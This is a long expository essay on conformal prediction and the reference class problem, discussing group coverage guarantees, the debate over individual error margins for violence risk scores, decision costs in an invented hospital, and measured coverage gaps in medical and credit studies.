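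Other methods extend the list. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires the right coverage among members of a group who received the same threshold. This would rule out the earlier program that randomly returned either every diagnosis or none, because its coverage is either 100 percent or zero among patients with the same threshold. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on the true answer as well as on recorded features. A hospital could then ask for 90 percent coverage among older patients who have bleeding in the brain, though a doctor can't tell in advance whether her patient is one of them.

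### Why rare groups get weaker guarantees

The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues averages over the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, asks what a hospital can say about the one it has. He studies a simpler method that fits the adjustments once and uses them for every new patient. For a list of d groups and n calibration cases, the miss rate in a group with share p of the population is at most

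α + c × [ √( (α/p) × (d log n + t)/n ) + (d log n + t)/(pn) ].

This bound holds for all listed groups at once, with a probability of at least 1 − 3 log₂(n) e^(−t). A larger t gives more certainty but a weaker bound. The constant c is the same for every problem, but Duchi doesn't calculate it, so a hospital can't use the formula to calculate its worst possible coverage rate. The formula does show how the guarantee changes with group size.

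The share p appears only together with n, and pn is the number of calibration cases the hospital can expect from the group. The main error term is proportional to 1/√(pn), just like the standard error of a simple count. The table compares this term across groups when there are 1,000 calibration cases:

| Group's share of patients | Expected calibration cases | Main error term, relative to the whole population |
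|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 500 | 1.4 |
| 15 percent | 150 | 2.6 |
| 3 percent | 30 | 5.8 |

The bound is weaker for rare groups because the hospital has less evidence about how large their prediction sets need to be. Adding groups to the list also weakens the bound for every group, including the common ones. With four times as many groups, the main term doubles.

Duchi cites a proof that, for non-overlapping groups, no method based on score thresholds can improve on this kind of bound by more than logarithmic factors. In his simulations, the simple method's coverage was too low, especially with fewer than about ten calibration cases per group. Under an approximation he quotes for normally distributed features, overall coverage in that situation is about 86 percent when the target is 90. Setting a higher target removed most of the shortfall in the simulations,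 but Duchi has no proof that it always will.

### The patient the models disagree about

Roth and Tolbert write that their method "does not (and cannot) eliminate the individual reference class problem". Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a person they call Kasey, after the philosopher who raised the objection. If two models agree within one point for 99 percent of people and Kasey is in the other 1 percent, he has little reason to be pleased that they agree about other people.

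They reply that there can't be many people in Kasey's position, so an institution can practically treat them differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person. This seems a sensible policy for a hospital. If two models of coverage disagree about 50 of its 1,000 patients, a doctor can check those 50 prediction sets more carefully and assume the lower coverage rate when deciding whether to order more tests.

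But the 50 patients may have a lot in common. Roth and colleagues prove that, for any group with share p of the population, the average forecasts of two reconciled models differ by at most

α/p + ε.

With α and ε both at 0.05, the formula gives 15 points for a group that makes up half of all patients and 38 points for men over 60, who make up 15 percent. For older men with diabetes it gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Agreement about 95 percent of patients therefore doesn't rule out serious disagreement about the kind of patient a doctor is treating. A hospital should check who the other 5 percent are before deciding that the disagreement is rare enough to ignore.

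Both models can still be wrong about the patients on whom they agree. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one in which God has already picked half the days at random to be rainy. A forecaster who knows only the date could never use the weather record to tell which world it is. Tomorrow's true probability of rain is 50 percent in the first world, but either zero or 100 percent in the second. In the second world, two forecasters without access to God's list would both predict 50 percent, so they would agree perfectly and both be wrong by 50 points every day.

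An ordinary gap in the records can have a similar effect. Suppose the hospital doesn't record diabetes, and its sets are right for 24 percent of the 30 older men with diabetes and 74 percent of the 120 without. The overall rate for older men is then 64 percent. Two models that both predict 64 percent for every older man are consistent with all the recorded data, so Reconcile would not correct either of them.

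Roth and colleagues would tell the hospital to start recording diabetes, since their procedure doesn't need more data when records are more detailed. This is good advice, but it may not be enough, because the procedure looks for errors only where the two models' predictions differ. If neither model uses the new entry, both will still predict 64 percent and the procedure will stop at once. Somebody has to suspect that diabetes matters, and then build a model that uses it or challenge the existing one. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections move predictions towards the truth but may stop well short of it.

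### When agreement leads to worse decisions

Roth and Tolbert also claim that a health system that keeps reconciling its models will never have to choose between two equally good models that recommend substantially different actions. An earlier paper, *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024), casts doubt on this by showing that two models can agree completely after Reconcile and still lead to worse decisions than one of them did before.

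Here is their proof with numbers filled in. There are two equally common kinds of patient. Those of the first kind are never ill and those of the second kind always are, but neither model has discovered this. The hospital treats anyone whose forecast is above 50 percent:

| | True rate of illness | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
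| Second kind | 100 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |

Model 2's forecasts are 20 points higher for everyone, and their average of 50 percent matches the overall rate. Reconcile therefore adds 20 points to all of Model 1's forecasts. The models now agree exactly, and Model 1's Brier score has improved from 0.40 to 0.36. But acting on Model 1's forecasts now means treating only the healthy half, which is wrong for every patient, whereas the original forecasts led to treating nobody, which was wrong for half of them.

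Both models in this example give higher forecasts to the healthy patients, and real models are rarely this bad. But the example shows that a lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a small correction can move a forecast across the treatment threshold. Two models' forecasts can be within 5 points of each other and still fall on opposite sides of it. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) similarly notes that, near a 50 percent cut-off, slight changes from sampling noise or overfitting can reverse individual decisions without worsening overall calibration.

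Du and colleagues fix their example by adding groups based on the recommended action, such as everyone a model would treat. Counting the illnesses in that group would show that the corrected Model 1 treats only healthy people. This seems like the right change to Roth and Tolbert's method, though it requires the hospital to list in advance which decisions it will use the forecasts for.

### Whether there was a problem to solve

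Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further than Roth and Tolbert and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability is the output of some prediction method, which turns a simplified description of a situation into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have described her differently and given another figure, and Höltgen sees no need for either figure to be the true probability.

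He judges forecasts by whether they are calibrated on a set of cases, meaning that the forecast probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, so he advises people to choose a method that guarantees calibration on the sets they care about.

This is a reasonable answer for a hospital, which can choose the groups of patients for whom it wants accurate totals. It also avoids the assumption, common in talk of "true individual probabilities", that each patient has a hidden number that a good enough model would find. But it is of very little use to the patient, who cares only about his own case. By Höltgen's definition, a forecast is calibrated on a single case only if it is 100 percent when the event happens and zero when it doesn't.

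## The view that the level is a rule for many decisions

A hospital that follows Höltgen's advice gets accurate totals for the groups it cares about. Some people think this is enough. They believe a coverage rate is worth using if it reduces losses over a long series of decisions, whether or not any patient has an individual probability.

This goes beyond Neyman, whose theory left open which rate to use for someone who belongs to several groups. Someone who judges rates by their results can say that an insurance company, for example, should group its customers in whatever way loses it the least money. If it charges smokers and non-smokers the same premium, a rival can attract the non-smokers with a lower one, leaving the company with the customers who cost it most. The company will see from its accounts that smoking matters, even though nobody knows when a particular smoker will die.

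Many people still feel that a figure about a group can't justify a decision about one person, especially when the decision could ruin that person's life. Psychologists and statisticians argued for years about this objection as it applies to scores that estimate the risk of violence.

### Violence risk scores

Courts and hospitals use checklists such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Static-99 to help decide which offenders to release. Each range of scores comes with the rate at which earlier offenders in that range became violent again. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that the margins of error for one person are so large that the results are "virtually meaningless".

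They used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people reoffended, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's true rate is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

In the highest Static-99 category, 52 percent of 129 people reoffended, and the formula gives an interval from 43 to 60 percent. To get an interval for one person, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the 52 percent but set n to 1:

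[ 0.52 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 + 0.96) ] / 4.84 = (2.44 ± 2.16) / 4.84.

That is roughly 6 to 95 percent. They did the same for every category of both checklists, and all the individual intervals overlapped. In the lowest VRAG category, none of the 11 people reoffended, and the interval for an individual was 0 to 79 percent. In the highest category, all nine people reoffended, and the interval was 21 to 100 percent.

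Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that with 1 in place of n "the formulae just don't mean anything". The biostatistician Peter Imrey and Dawid (2015) gave the fullest explanation in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. They point out that the formula describes how much the share of reoffenders varies between samples of n people, and in a sample of one that share can only be 0 or 1, not 0.52.

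The formula fails even for a real sample of one. If the true rate is 20 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that the person sampled will reoffend. When that happens, the interval is 21 to 100 percent, which excludes the true rate. So this "95 percent" interval contains the true rate only 80 percent of the time.

Above all, the interval is for the group's rate, whatever the value of n. Setting n = 1 calculates it as if the researchers had data on only one of the 129 people. It also puts the middle of the interval about four-fifths of the way from the observed rate to 50 percent, which is why such different groups got such similar intervals.

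Hanson and Howard raised another objection in 2010. A person either reoffends or doesn't, so a range meant to include 95 percent of the possible outcomes must run from zero to one whenever the probability of reoffending is between 5 and 95 percent. They imagined a test that sorts offenders into one group with a 94 percent reoffending rate and another with a 6 percent rate. Such a test would transform the work of prisons and parole boards, yet its ranges for individuals in the two groups would overlap completely. The ranges would also overlap completely if a psychologist called one offender "high risk" and another "low risk" without giving numbers, unless she meant probabilities above 95 and below 5 percent.

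### Bets on single pennies

In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, Mossman (2015) retells the dispute as a story about gambling. Aunt Dorothy leaves her nieces, Mary and Kathy, nine large jars of pennies on condition that they use them for small bets. They bet on tickets that pay $1 if a penny drawn from a particular jar comes from the Denver mint. One sister names a price for the ticket, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. After 618 draws, the results for the nine jars exactly match those for the nine VRAG categories.

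A sister who names a price should set it at her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies in that jar. If the price were higher, the other sister would gain by selling the bet, and if it were lower, she would gain by buying it. The right price for a bet on one penny therefore depends on earlier draws from the jar, even though those draws are data about a group.

Someone who thought such data useless for single draws might ignore the jars and charge 31 cents every time, since 192 of the 618 pennies came from Denver. But in the eighth jar, 22 of 29 did. If that proportion holds for the whole jar, her sister could buy tickets on it at 31 cents and gain an average of about 45 cents per ticket.

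The sisters sometimes disagree on a price. Mary estimates each jar separately, and for the fourth jar, with 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, she would charge about 17 cents. Kathy has heard that Denver pennies became rarer while their aunt was filling the jars, so she fits a trend to all nine jars. She would gladly buy at 17 cents because she is fairly confident that the fourth jar's share of Denver pennies is higher than 17%. Over enough bets, their winnings will show whose method is better.

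A wide margin of error doesn't change this advice. Mossman and Sellke discuss a policy of confining everyone in a category whose reoffending rate is above a threshold. If the confidence interval for a category includes the threshold, the estimate may well lead to the wrong decision. Deciding by whether the estimate is above or below the threshold is still a sensible strategy.

The story is simpler than practice in one way, because the sisters bet on pennies from the same jars they have been sampling. Mossman accepts that people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different places, so a rate measured in one place may not hold in another.

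### Individualized risk

Imrey and Dawid call the rate among people with the same score an "individualized" risk. This rate depends on facts about the person but describes the group. An individual risk would be the person's own tendency to reoffend, which might differ from that of everyone else with his score.

Data with one outcome per person can't reveal individual risks. If 60 percent of a large population reoffend, everyone may have a 60 percent risk, or 60 percent may be certain to reoffend and the others certain not to. In both cases, the chance that two people picked at random both reoffend is 36 percent, and following more people wouldn't show which case is true.

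To tell whether each person's behaviour is certain, researchers would need to observe the same people repeatedly. If it were certain, each person would do the same thing every time. Doctors can observe migraines or epileptic seizures many times in the same patient. But nobody can release an offender five times to see how often he attacks someone, and a hospital can't keep drawing new diagnoses for one patient's illness.

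Hart and Cooke returned to the subject in 2013 with a more standard method, logistic regression. They built a new scoring tool from the records of 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom were investigated, charged or convicted again. The intervals for individuals still overlapped almost completely. Hart and Cooke concluded that such tools can't estimate one person's risk with reasonable precision, and that the margins of error are "either large, unknown, or incalculable".

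But Imrey and Dawid show that these were intervals for the average rate among people with a given score. They were wide because 90 offenders are a small sample. If 13 percent of 100,000 offenders reoffended, the interval would run from 12.8 to 13.2 percent. Even the existing VRAG data give narrower intervals if one assumes that risk rises steadily with the score. The interval for the fifth category, for example, shrinks from 27–44 percent to 27–35 percent.

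Hart and his colleagues were right that nobody can calculate a margin of error for a person's own risk from such data, and Imrey and Dawid agree. But Hart and his colleagues were wrong to infer that the scores are useless for decisions. If courts can tell groups with high rates from groups with low rates, and act on the difference, they can reduce both violence and needless confinement without knowing which individuals benefited.

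The two sides were closer than their language suggests. The 2007 paper accepted that the scores could help with low-stakes choices, such as how often to see an offender, because the benefits across the group might outweigh many individual errors. This reasoning justifies using the scores as a rule for many decisions. The remaining dispute is whether it is acceptable when a mistake takes away years of someone's life.

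### When a further test pays

The invented hospital with 1,000 patients faces a similar choice. Its prediction sets missed the true diagnosis for 100 of them. Suppose a further test always finds the true diagnosis, and the money, time and discomfort it takes add up to a loss of 12. If the set missed the diagnosis, the test prevents a loss of 100. Testing everyone in a group is therefore worthwhile, on average, if the sets miss the diagnosis for more than 12 percent of the group.

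If future patients resemble past ones, these are the costs per 1,000:

| Who has the test | Cost of testing | Loss from untested misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Everybody | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| All men | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Everyone over 60 | 3,600 | 4,600 | 8,200 |

A hospital that knew only the 90 percent coverage rate would test nobody. By using the published rates for age groups, it can save 1,800 without forming any opinion about a patient's own probability. This is the best argument for the view, since the financial saving doesn't depend on how philosophers resolve questions about individual probabilities.

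The doctor treating one patient may still need to know more. The published totals allow these miss rates for each combination of sex and age:

| | Possible miss rate | Does the test pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 0 to 9 percent | No |
| Women over 60 | 0 to 20 percent | Depends on the rate |
| Men under 60 | 5 to 13 percent | Depends on the rate |
| Men over 60 | 16 to 36 percent | Yes |

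For a man over 60, every possible rate in his row favours the test, as do the published miss rates for men (14 percent) and for people over 60 (18 percent). His doctor can order the test without deciding which of these figures applies to him.

A woman over 60 is a harder case. The sets miss 6 percent of women, which is a reason not to test her, but 18 percent of people over 60, which is a reason to test her. The miss rate for women over 60 could be above or below the threshold, so whether she is tested depends entirely on which group the hospital puts her in.

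If the hospital tests all its older patients, its total loss will be 8,200 whatever the missing figures are. If it tests only the older men, the loss will be 6,400 if the sets never miss older women and 9,400 if they miss 20 percent of them. The average loss from testing only the men would be 7,900 if every count compatible with the totals were equally likely. A hospital that wants the lowest average loss would therefore test only the men, while one that wants to limit its worst result would test the women too. Both choices are reasonable, so adding up losses doesn't determine which to make until the hospital has decided how cautious to be.

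Here it is sensible to check the records and count how many older women the sets missed. If they missed none, the hospital can stop testing older women and save 1,800. When the rates are accurate, splitting a group can't raise the lowest achievable cost, because the hospital can always treat both parts alike. But in a group as small as 30 patients, the observed rate could easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

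### How much a miss costs

The discussion so far has treated every miss as equally harmful. A coverage level limits how often the sets miss, but not how much harm the misses do. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) presents a method that chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution of outcomes that the coverage guarantee allows. This requires weighing the worst loss inside the set against possible losses outside it.

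A simplified version shows why both matter. Take a group of patients whose sets contain only "migraine" and "tension headache", and assume that these sets really are right 90 percent of the time. Sending such a patient home costs at most 5 if the set is right. If the worst illness outside the set would cost 100, the expected loss from sending them home is at most

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 per patient,

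and a scan that costs 50 isn't worthwhile. If the worst illness is a bleed in the brain and costs 1,000, the limit rises to 104.5. A cautious doctor would then order the scan, although the sets and their coverage rate are the same.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets are the best form of information for someone who wants to optimise value at risk, a measure from finance. For the doctor, value at risk would be the loss that she stays within in all but a chosen share of cases, such as 10 percent. She can then compare actions by their worst results inside the set, and would send the headache patients home in both examples, because 5 is less than 50. But optimising value at risk seems the wrong aim for a doctor if some of the remaining 10 percent might die.

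Anyone who wants to minimise average losses usually needs the probability of each outcome too. A commenter on Hullman's blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024) gives the example of two people on probation. The first has a 10 percent chance of committing a violent offence and an 80 percent chance of committing a non-violent one. For the second, the chances are 20 and 5 percent. If a violent offence is five times as bad as a non-violent one, the first person has the higher expected harm, at 1.3 against 1.05. If it is ten times as bad, the second does, at 2.05 against 1.8. A list of possible offences with a coverage level wouldn't be enough to make this comparison.

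The decision can also change the outcome the set was meant to predict. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, stress that valid coverage alone doesn't determine what to do, especially in such cases. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know what would happen under each, but will see what happens under only one. If a court confines an offender, nobody learns what he would have done if released.

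### Correcting mistakes later

Ben Recht, the critic of conformal prediction, thinks coverage often matters less than the chance to correct a mistake. In a passage Hullman quotes, he writes, "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." He argues that if people can, a single best prediction followed by further action is enough for nearly optimal decisions. For example, a patient whose first treatment fails can come back and try another.

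The testing example shows how far this goes. If a patient whose diagnosis the set missed will return in time for effective treatment, an early test prevents less harm, and it pays only at a higher miss rate:

| Loss that the test prevents | Miss rate above which it pays | Man over 60 | Woman over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Don't test | Don't test |
| 50 | 24 percent | Depends on the rate | Don't test |
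| 100 | 12 percent | Test | Depends on the rate |
| 1,000 | 1.2 percent | Test | Depends on the rate |

Recht is right about the first row. When mistakes are easy to correct, the test isn't worth 12 even if every set is wrong, so coverage doesn't affect the decision. In the other rows, at least one patient's treatment still depends on the rate.

Hullman agrees that a doctor can often revise a treatment plan, but replies that at any moment the doctor still has to decide with the information she has. A reader of the post adds that many medical decisions leave little room for correction. After a wrong diagnosis the doctor will have further choices, but they are usually worse than the ones she had at the start, as with the patient whom the hospital sends home with a bleed in his brain.

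The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on the same post, distinguishes a series of small decisions from one large one. When stakes are low and there are many chances to adapt, he considers it reasonable for people to go by expected value, because ten small losses are about ten times as bad as one. For a single large decision with little chance to adapt, he thinks they should pay more attention to uncertainty. In his example, an election forecast gives a candidate an expected 49 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best single prediction is that she will lose, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, she has about a 37 percent chance of winning, which someone planning a government should not ignore.

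Gelman's distinction limits how far long-run results can justify a rate. Each of the thousands of decisions the hospital makes is small for the hospital, but it may be the largest of the patient's life.

### Who bears the misses

If the hospital tests everyone over 60, its total loss falls from 10,000 to 8,200. But the 700 patients under 60 go untested, and the sets miss 46 of them. Each of those 46 bears a loss of 100, while the other 654 each avoid the loss of 12 from a test. An insurance company would collect a little from all 700 and pay the 46. A hospital usually can't do that, and no payment would make up for a death.

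One defence of the policy is that the younger patients would have chosen it themselves. Knowing only their age, each could expect to lose 6.6 on average without the test and a certain 12 with it. This is a good argument if they all care equally about a missed diagnosis. But a woman under 60 with young children might count a missed diagnosis as a loss of 300, and for her the test would be worthwhile at any miss rate above 4 percent. The hospital should ask her how much a missed diagnosis matters to her, since its figure of 100 is also an average. Her doctor still couldn't tell whether she should have the test, because the possible miss rates for women under 60 run from zero to 9 percent.

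The policy with the lowest total loss can also concentrate the losses on one group. If the test cost 40 instead of 12, the hospital would minimize its total loss by testing nobody, even if it knew that the sets miss 36 percent of men over 60. Those men make up 15 percent of its patients, but they would bear 54 of the 100 misses. The hospital might reasonably accept a higher total to avoid this, but it would then be applying some principle of fairness as well as summing its losses.

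Decisions based on violence risk scores often burden some people to benefit others, whereas the patient who bears the burden of a test is also the one it might save. Of the 112 people in the three highest VRAG categories, 72 reoffended and 40 did not. A policy of confining all 112 would have taken away the freedom of those 40 for the sake of other people's safety. They couldn't have accepted it as a good bet for themselves, as a patient can with a test.

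Mossman and Sellke answer that any policy leads to errors of this kind unless the people running it are omniscient, and that a judge who relies on intuition makes them too. This is a strong reply to anyone who would replace the scores with intuition, but not to someone who objects to confining people for what they might do. Mossman says he shares this objection, and that it is a moral or legal one with no bearing on the precision of the scores. Releasing all 112 people would also have harmed the victims of the 72.

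## How far coverage falls for identifiable people

The invented hospital's prediction sets missed the true diagnosis for 6 percent of women and 18 percent of people over 60, and who should have a further test depended on differences like that. If real gaps were only one or two percentage points, a doctor's choice of group for her patient would rarely matter. Researchers have measured the gaps in several fields, and some are at least as large as the invented ones.

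Coverage can fall short because a group is harder to predict than the rest of the population, because an outcome is rare, or because a hospital uses the method on patients who differ from those in the calibration data. The remedy and its drawbacks depend on the cause.

### Heart attacks in a national survey

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used 442,067 American adults' answers to a 2022 telephone health survey. Their models predicted from a person's other answers whether that person had ever had a diagnosed heart attack, as 5.7 percent had. Each prediction set could contain "yes", "no" or both, and the coverage level was 90 percent. The researchers measured coverage on about 88,000 held-out respondents and repeated the procedure with five random splits of the data.

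Overall coverage was about 90 percent, the intended level. But it was 94 percent for women and 86 percent for men, and it fell from 99 percent at ages 18 to 39 to 82 percent at ages 60 and over. The prediction sets were least reliable for the people at highest risk. Three very different kinds of model gave almost the same figures, and chance can't explain gaps this wide in groups this large.

These gaps are large enough to change decisions. A further test is worth doing if the sets miss more than 12 percent of a group, given the costs assumed for the invented hospital. A doctor using that threshold would test men and people over 60, but not women or people under 40.

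Coverage was 82 percent among people over 60, but it was much lower for those who received a single answer. There were only two possible answers, so a set containing both couldn't be wrong, and 59 percent of people over 60 received such a set. All the misses, 18 percent of the age group, therefore fell on the other 41 percent, and 44 percent of their answers were wrong. Across the whole sample, the sets missed about 10 percent of people, but fewer than 6 percent had had a heart attack, so at least four in ten misses were false alarms.

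Bin Tareaf and colleagues then calibrated separately for each combination of sex and age group:

| | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds | Sets with both answers, one threshold | Sets with both answers, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 94 percent | 90 percent | 36.2 percent | 29.4 percent |
| Men | 86 percent | 90 percent | 37.8 percent | 43.0 percent |
| Ages 18–39 | 99 percent | 90 percent | 3.5 percent | 0 percent |
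| Ages 40–59 | 95 percent | 90 percent | 29.5 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Ages 60 and over | 82 percent | 90 percent | 58.6 percent | 71.2 percent |

This brought coverage to 90 percent for every group in the table. For people over 60, it did so by giving 71 percent of them both answers, which leaves the decision to the doctor. Only 28.8 percent received a single answer, and about a third of those answers were still wrong, because the sets missed the true answer for 9.9 percent of the age group. Most of these errors must be false alarms, because a lone "no" goes to the people at lowest risk, few of whom have had a heart attack. The 90 percent would therefore badly mislead a 65-year-old whose set contains only "yes", even though it is now the correct rate for his age group.

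The youngest group had the opposite problem. Their sets had been right 99 percent of the time, so calibrating them to 90 percent made them worse. The method gave 9.5 percent of these people an empty set, which rules out both "yes" and "no" and so is always wrong. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got better results by keeping the common threshold for people under 40 and using separate ones for everyone else. That seems the obvious policy, since the original sets for people under 40 already exceeded the 90 percent target.

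Calibrating by sex alone raised coverage for men to 90 percent but left it at 82 percent for people over 60. A hospital that checked coverage only by sex would have missed the shortfall for older people. Equal coverage does not guarantee equal help either, since Cresswell and colleagues found that equalizing coverage made the benefit to human users less equal.

### Alzheimer's patients with the least predictable decline

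The heart survey had hundreds of thousands of respondents. A study of a rarer disease may have only a few hundred patients, and separate calibration can then fail. The Alzheimer's audit, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, used records from 400 people in one cohort and 658 in another. Two models forecast each person's brain and memory measurements one to four years after a first visit. A later visit counted as covered only if every measurement was inside its predicted range.

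For each of nine attributes, the researchers chose one group in advance, usually the one at highest risk. In the first cohort, at a 90 percent level, ranges calibrated on all patients covered 91 percent of visits by men but only 83 percent of visits by patients who scored above 4 on a dementia rating scale. Coverage was 6 points too low on average for groups with high clinical or genetic risk. It was on target on average for demographic groups, although it was about 5 points too low for people over 80.

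One cause was that the forecasts for some groups were far off unusually often, which statisticians call a heavy tail. A range wide enough to cover 90 percent of all patients then covers less than 90 percent of the patients in these groups. More calibration data doesn't solve this. When the researchers calibrated the common range on a larger pool of patients, coverage for the group with high dementia scores dropped from 83 to 75 percent.

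Separate calibration gives such a group wider ranges, but it runs into the second cause, rarity. With too few calibration patients, the correct range is infinitely wide. The researchers used the largest error seen in the group instead, and coverage is then only

n / (n + 1)

for a group with n calibration patients. Four patients give 80 percent, whatever level the hospital announces. At a 95 percent level, separate calibration covered only 58 percent of visits by people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

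Calibrating ranges separately, the usual remedy for heavy tails, therefore often made coverage worse. Common ranges fell short for 44 percent of the high-risk groups, and separately calibrated ranges fell short for 71 percent. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for common ranges, 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and level, but the main text uses that count for combinations in which either method fell short.

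The researchers got the best results when they calibrated each group separately on a larger pool of patients and kept every group's threshold at or above the common one. This covered 91 percent of patients in the high-risk groups. Coverage for patients with high dementia scores reached 90 percent, but their ranges were about twice as wide as before. A range that wide may no longer help a family plan, though it more accurately reflects what the model can predict.

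Coverage was lowest for patients with two risk factors, APOE4 and a high dementia score. The common ranges covered 64 percent of their visits, and calibrating separately for APOE4 carriers raised this only to 73 percent. Those percentages match 14 and 16 visits out of 22, so the improvement is two visits.

### When the outcome is rare

A prediction set containing only "no heart attack" would have been right for 94 percent of the survey's respondents but wrong for everyone who had had a heart attack. A method can therefore exceed 90 percent coverage without ever detecting the outcome that matters.

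Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this with photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks to distinguish seven conditions and calibrated on 500 images. Overall coverage matched the required level, but it was above that level for ordinary moles, which are common, and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. The paper shows this on a graph without giving the rates. The figures of 92 and 62 percent for white and black patients, mentioned earlier, are hypothetical examples from the same paper.

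Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested prediction sets at a 90 percent coverage level on 15 public datasets. One dataset describes 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, 22 percent of whom defaulted. The sets contained the true outcome for only 57.7 percent of the clients who defaulted. If overall coverage was exactly 90 percent, coverage for clients who paid must have been about 99 percent.

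Calibrating separately for each outcome raised coverage among defaulters to 90.3 percent, but it lowers coverage among clients who pay. Out of 1,000 clients, about 779 pay. Under ordinary calibration, the sets would leave out "will pay" for about 7 of them. If their coverage fell to 90 percent, that number would rise to about 78, and a bank might refuse them credit. Across all 15 datasets, separate calibration raised the share of cases without exactly one answer from 12.5 to 38.3 percent, and someone has to review those cases.

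The worst result came from records of Scania trucks, in which 1.7 percent of cases were failures of the air pressure system. With some models, the prediction sets contained the true answer for only 0.8 percent of these failures. That is close to zero, the lowest coverage that the earlier formula for the worst-covered group allows for any group smaller than a tenth of the population.

However, nobody can tell which clients will default when a loan is granted. A bank can use the 57.7 percent to see how often its sets include default for clients who go on to default, but a client can't use it as the chance that her own set is right, because she doesn't know whether she will default. Similarly, a patient waiting for a biopsy doesn't yet know whether he has melanoma. He can use the rate for melanoma to judge whether the method is safe for screening, but he needs other figures to judge his own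 list of possible diagnoses.

Some groups of loan applicants may also be harder to predict. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that past discrimination can leave people with thin or unreliable credit histories, which make predictions about them less certain. The Taiwanese data can't show how much this matters for new applicants, because they describe people who already had a card. A lender would also have trouble measuring coverage for applicants, because it never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid.

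### When the patients come from somewhere else

Within a single population, a large group's coverage can fall only so far before overall coverage drops below the promised level. If the calibration cases came from a different population, this limit doesn't apply, and coverage can be poor for everyone.

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, using records from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5 percent of the 400 patients had the disease. With a target level of 90 percent, actual coverage on held-out patients from the same hospital ranged from 80 to 98 percent across the models. When Eniolade applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 24 percent of whom had the disease, coverage fell to between 21 and 25 percent.

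Eniolade calls this a stress test, and it was a harsh one because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features the models needed. Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. One model gave every Boston patient a single answer and was right for 23.7 percent of them. That is the share who had kidney disease, so a model that told everyone they had it would have been right just as often. A hospital could not have told from the prediction sets alone that the model was unfit to use.

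Coverage fell less in a more realistic transfer. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained a model on 140 pancreatic tumors to distinguish two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They then applied it to 150 tumors from another cohort, using four versions of conformal prediction at a 95 percent level. Coverage was 78 to 85 percent, although the model still separated the subtypes well.

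They also checked whether a small calibration set had caused the low coverage. Calibrating on three times as many tumors from the original cohort raised coverage to 93 percent at the 95 percent level, but coverage was only 82 percent at the 90 percent level and 77 percent at the 80 percent level. Recalibrating on tumors from the new cohort restored coverage at all three levels, but at the 95 percent level the method gave no single answer for about 61 percent of cases. At the 80 percent level, this happened in only 7 percent of cases, and actual coverage was 89 percent. A hospital might well prefer the 80 percent level if it could check that the 89 percent coverage was not due to chance.

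The true subtype of some tumors is also in doubt, because two established ways of labelling subtypes disagreed about 44 of the 150 tumors in the new cohort. Coverage measures agreement with one of these methods, and it could be quite different under the other.

A patient can find out in advance whether this problem applies to him by asking whether his hospital has calibrated the method on its own recent patients. If it hasn't, coverage rates measured elsewhere are weak evidence about his prediction set, even if they were measured for people of his age and sex.

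### Answers from a language model

People who question a language model also belong to groups, and a person's group can change with each question. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a way to give the model's answers a guarantee similar to coverage. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, scores how likely each is to be true, and deletes those that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold using answers that someone has already checked, so that at least 90 percent of filtered answers will contain no false claim.

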